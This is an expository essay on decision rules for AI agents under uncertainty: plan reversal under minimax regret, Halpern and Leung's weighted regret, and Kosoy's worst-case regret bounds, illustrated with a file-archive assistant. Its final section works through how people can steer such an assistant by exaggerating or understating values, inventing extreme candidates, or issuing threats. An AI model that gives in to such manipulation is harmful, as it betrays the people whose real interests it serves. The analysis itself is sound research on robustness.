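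A Bayesian agent, which uses the expected value rule and updates by Bayes' rule, doesn't reverse its plan. With equal priors, a log that points to dates raises the probability of that candidate to 0.75. Sorting by date then averages 3.75, which is still more than 3. The same holds for any prior, because a plan's average value beforehand is the average of its values after each possible signal, weighted by the signal's probability, so improving the choice after any one signal improves the whole plan. With a prior of 0.9 on dates, the agent would sort by date even if the log pointed to subjects, but it would have planned to do so from the start.

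### Changing the plan without learning anything

A regret agent may reverse even when it learns nothing, because its earlier actions remove options from the menu. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, use this to explain procrastination. A student has two days before an exam that may be hard or easy. These values fit the conditions of their example:

| Plan | Exam is hard | Exam is easy | Largest regret on day one |
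|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | **6** |
| Play both days | 2 | 7 | 8 |

The student plays on the first day and plans to study on the second. By then, she can no longer study on both days. If she compares only the two remaining plans, studying can fall short by 3 and playing by 2, so she plays again. If she still measures regret against the plan she gave up, the figures remain 6 for studying and 8 for playing, so she studies.

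Halpern and Leung prove that this remedy always works if the agent learns nothing new and keeps comparing every plan that was available at the start, including those it can no longer carry out. They also show that it isn't enough once the agent learns something. The remedy wouldn't help with the search log, because the assistant's regrets there already use the best value of 5 under each candidate.

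Lost options can't affect what happens next, so keeping them in the comparison may seem odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proof by Peter Hammond that agents who don't maximise expected utility must either be inconsistent over time or let something other than the consequences still open to them affect their choices. A designer who rejects expected value therefore has to accept one of the two.

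### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to choose a policy at the start and keep to it. Maximin and minimax regret both recommend following the search log when the assistant compares whole policies, so an assistant that can't reconsider gets 3.75. But the designers have to list the possible signals in advance, and the assistant has to carry out choices that its own rule would reject by the time it acts. If the designers gave it a poor candidate set, the commitment also prevents it from correcting that mistake.

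An agent can reach the same result without a fixed plan if it remembers what it would have done after other signals. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements an update of this kind from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that use worst-case expected values over sets of probability distributions. When evidence rules out some possible histories, the agent keeps the value it expected in them as a fixed amount, called an offset.

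Suppose the log points to dates. Under the candidate that favours dates, the log had a 0.75 chance of doing so, and following it would have been worth 0 if it had pointed to subjects. Sorting by date therefore scores 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.75, and the mixed scheme scores 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 0 = 2.25. Under the other candidate, the log had only a 0.25 chance of pointing to dates, and following it would have been worth 5 if it had pointed to subjects. Sorting by date scores 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 5 = 3.75, and the mixed scheme scores 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 5 = 4.5. The worst case is 3.75 for sorting by date and 2.25 for the mixed scheme, so the assistant sorts by date as planned. The drawback is that two assistants in the same position with the same evidence may act differently because they had different plans for signals they never received.

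Another remedy is to restrict what the agent may believe. Halpern and Leung prove that a regret agent never reverses if its set of probability distributions meets a condition called rectangularity. Roughly, if the set contains several beliefs about what each observation would mean, it must also contain every way of combining them. In the archive example, the assistant must then include the possibility that the log is always wrong. Following the log now has a worst case of 0 and a largest regret of 5. The assistant therefore chooses the mixed scheme both before and after seeing the log, which is consistent, but only because it ignores a useful signal.

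### Weighted regret

Updating each distribution in a set separately can also prevent learning. Halpern and Leung's *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* gives the example of a delivery robot that falls downstairs while carrying 1,000 cupcakes. Either one cupcake is broken or ten are, depending on the height of the stairs. Continuing has a utility of 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are, and going back has a utility of 0. The robot can also open the box and count, which reduces its utility by 4,999 but lets it make the right choice. Under minimax regret, it opens the box.

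Now a passer-by reports that the first 100 cupcakes are fine. This is much more likely if only one cupcake is broken than if ten are. But under the hypothesis that ten are broken, it is still certain that ten are broken, now all among the other 900. Updating each hypothesis separately therefore changes nothing that matters to the robot. The same would be true even if the passer-by had found 990 good cupcakes.

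Halpern and Leung solve this by giving each hypothesis a weight between 0 and 1. After each piece of evidence, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of that evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights so that the highest is 1. It multiplies each option's expected regret under a hypothesis by that hypothesis's weight and picks the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. After the passer-by's report, the weight on ten broken cupcakes falls to about 0.39, and the largest weighted regret from continuing falls to about 3,900. That is below the 4,999 for opening the box, so the robot continues.

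In the archive example, both candidates start with a weight of 1. When the log is evidence for dates, the other candidate's weight falls to 0.25/0.75, or one third. Sorting by date then has a largest weighted regret of 5/3, or about 1.67, compared with 2 for the mixed scheme, so the assistant sorts by date.

The assistant would not always follow a useful signal. If the log were right 65 per cent of the time, following it would have a largest regret of 1.75 before the assistant read it, so the assistant would plan to follow it. After reading it, the assistant would give the other candidate a weight of about 0.54. Sorting by date would then have a largest weighted regret of about 2.7, so the assistant would switch to the mixed scheme. It reverses its plan in this way whenever the log's accuracy is between 60 and about 71 per cent, while a Bayesian agent with equal priors would follow the log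 throughout that range.

Weighted regret becomes more like expected value as evidence accumulates. If the source of the observations stays the same, the weights almost certainly concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth. Halpern and Leung warn against using the method when the source keeps changing, which could be a problem if an owner's tastes drift. The agent's choices also still depend on the menu. An agent could avoid reversals by working backwards from its own future choices, but it would have to decide which plans to measure regret against. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), the full version of the paper, leaves open how to define such planning for a regret agent.

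### Kosoy's case for worst-case expected value

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on learning theory for AI alignment, argues that minimax regret fits learning poorly and that worst-case expected value fits it better. Her rule is more flexible than maximin over a list of candidates. Each of her hypotheses describes only part of the world. For example, it might give exact probabilities for how objects move but only a range of probabilities for what people do. The agent can use a prior over these hypotheses, but it plans for the worst case wherever a hypothesis doesn't give exact probabilities.

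In learning theory, "regret" means the total shortfall from some benchmark over many rounds, so the dispute is about which benchmark to use. According to Kosoy, the closest thing to learning with minimax regret is comparing the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight. One objection is that no agent may be able to do well by that standard. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a proof that in some multi-step problems, the shortfall must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

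Her other objection is that the comparison assumes the world would have behaved the same way if the agent had acted differently, but people react to what the agent does. An owner who saw the assistant reorganise her files on Monday might name them differently on Tuesday, so Tuesday's files are a poor guide to what another policy would have achieved.

Appel and Kosoy instead compare what the agent earns with the most it could have guaranteed itself if it had known which hypothesis was true. Suppose that under the true hypothesis one action earns between 2 and 9 a day and another earns between 4 and 5. The second action gives the best guarantee, 4 a day, or 400 over 100 days. An agent that earned 380 would have a regret of 20, even if the first action would have earned 900.

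They prove that this kind of regret can grow roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds roughly halves the average shortfall per round. The result holds even if an opponent responds to the agent's past behaviour. One of their examples is an AI system managing investments while other traders try to profit from its habits. Such opponents can't keep the agent's long-run average much below the guarantee.

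Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, find a special case that an agent can learn in polynomial time with the same square-root growth. In a simpler version of their method, the agent repeats one action for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the range the agent treats as possible, the agent widens that range. It then tries the action with the best worst case, or one it can't yet make sense of. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalisations of this special case are NP-hard. Experiments are also at an early stage. Aryal and colleagues tested their agent only on simple problems in which the state doesn't change, where it had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents.

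The theorems give good support to Kosoy's choice of benchmark when an agent learns about an environment it can't fully describe. They give less support when the agent is uncertain about values, because the agent in these papers knows its reward function and sees the outcome of every round. The archive assistant may see exactly what happened to the files and still not know whether the owner is pleased. Kosoy and Pathak suggest, as motivation for their work, that efficient learners are important for AI alignment, but they haven't proved it.

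### Invented candidates, exaggeration and threats

A trader can exploit an agent without knowing anything about its owner. People whose values the agent is trying to serve can also exploit it, by misreporting those values. Suppose H1 and H2 in the original archive example come from two people, and the designers keep the weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Attempt to change the choice | Expected value | Maximin | Minimax regret |
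|---|---|---|---|
| The H2 person exaggerates all values to get A | Works above 12 times | Already picks A | Works above 5 times |
| The H1 person exaggerates all values to get C | Already picks C | Never works | Works above 2 times |
| Someone threatens a loss of L if the assistant reorganises anything, with a 1% chance of meaning it | Picks A if L is above about 634 | Already picks A | Picks A if L is above 10 |

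Minimax regret is the easiest rule to manipulate by exaggeration here. The H1 person could also get C chosen without changing either end of the scale, by claiming that a partial reorganisation is worth less than 2 instead of 6. B's largest regret would then exceed C's, which is 8.

The most effective lie under maximin is to understate the value of every option. The H1 person gains nothing by exaggerating the benefits of C, but can make the assistant pick C by subtracting more than 14 from every value they report. Giving the status quo the value zero under every candidate prevents this, but the H2 person still has a veto.

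People can also invent extreme candidates. A well-founded prior gives the expected value rule some protection against this, but only if the designers also question the stakes people report. The worst-case rules lack this protection.

Normalising each person's values to the same range cancels simple exaggeration, but not every kind of misreporting. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general limit on rules that choose without randomising. If people may report any preferences and at least three options can win, either one person always decides or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting.

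Threats can also make a Bayesian agent reverse its plan. Suppose someone will threaten the assistant only if they expect it to give in. An assistant known to refuse faces no threat and averages 6.4 from C, while one known to give in chooses A and gets 0. The assistant should therefore plan to refuse. But if a threat of a 1,000-point loss arrives anyway, with a 1 per cent chance of being real, C averages about −3.7 and A is worth 0, so an assistant that decides afresh using expected value gives in. The earlier argument that a Bayesian agent never reverses relied on the signals being independent of the agent's policy, but here the threat depends on that policy.

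In theory, committing to a policy at the start would deter this kind of threat. It works only if the other person can tell that the commitment is real. If someone makes threats regardless, the assistant would have to accept the risk of the loss. It is still unclear whether designers could make such a commitment credible to strangers.
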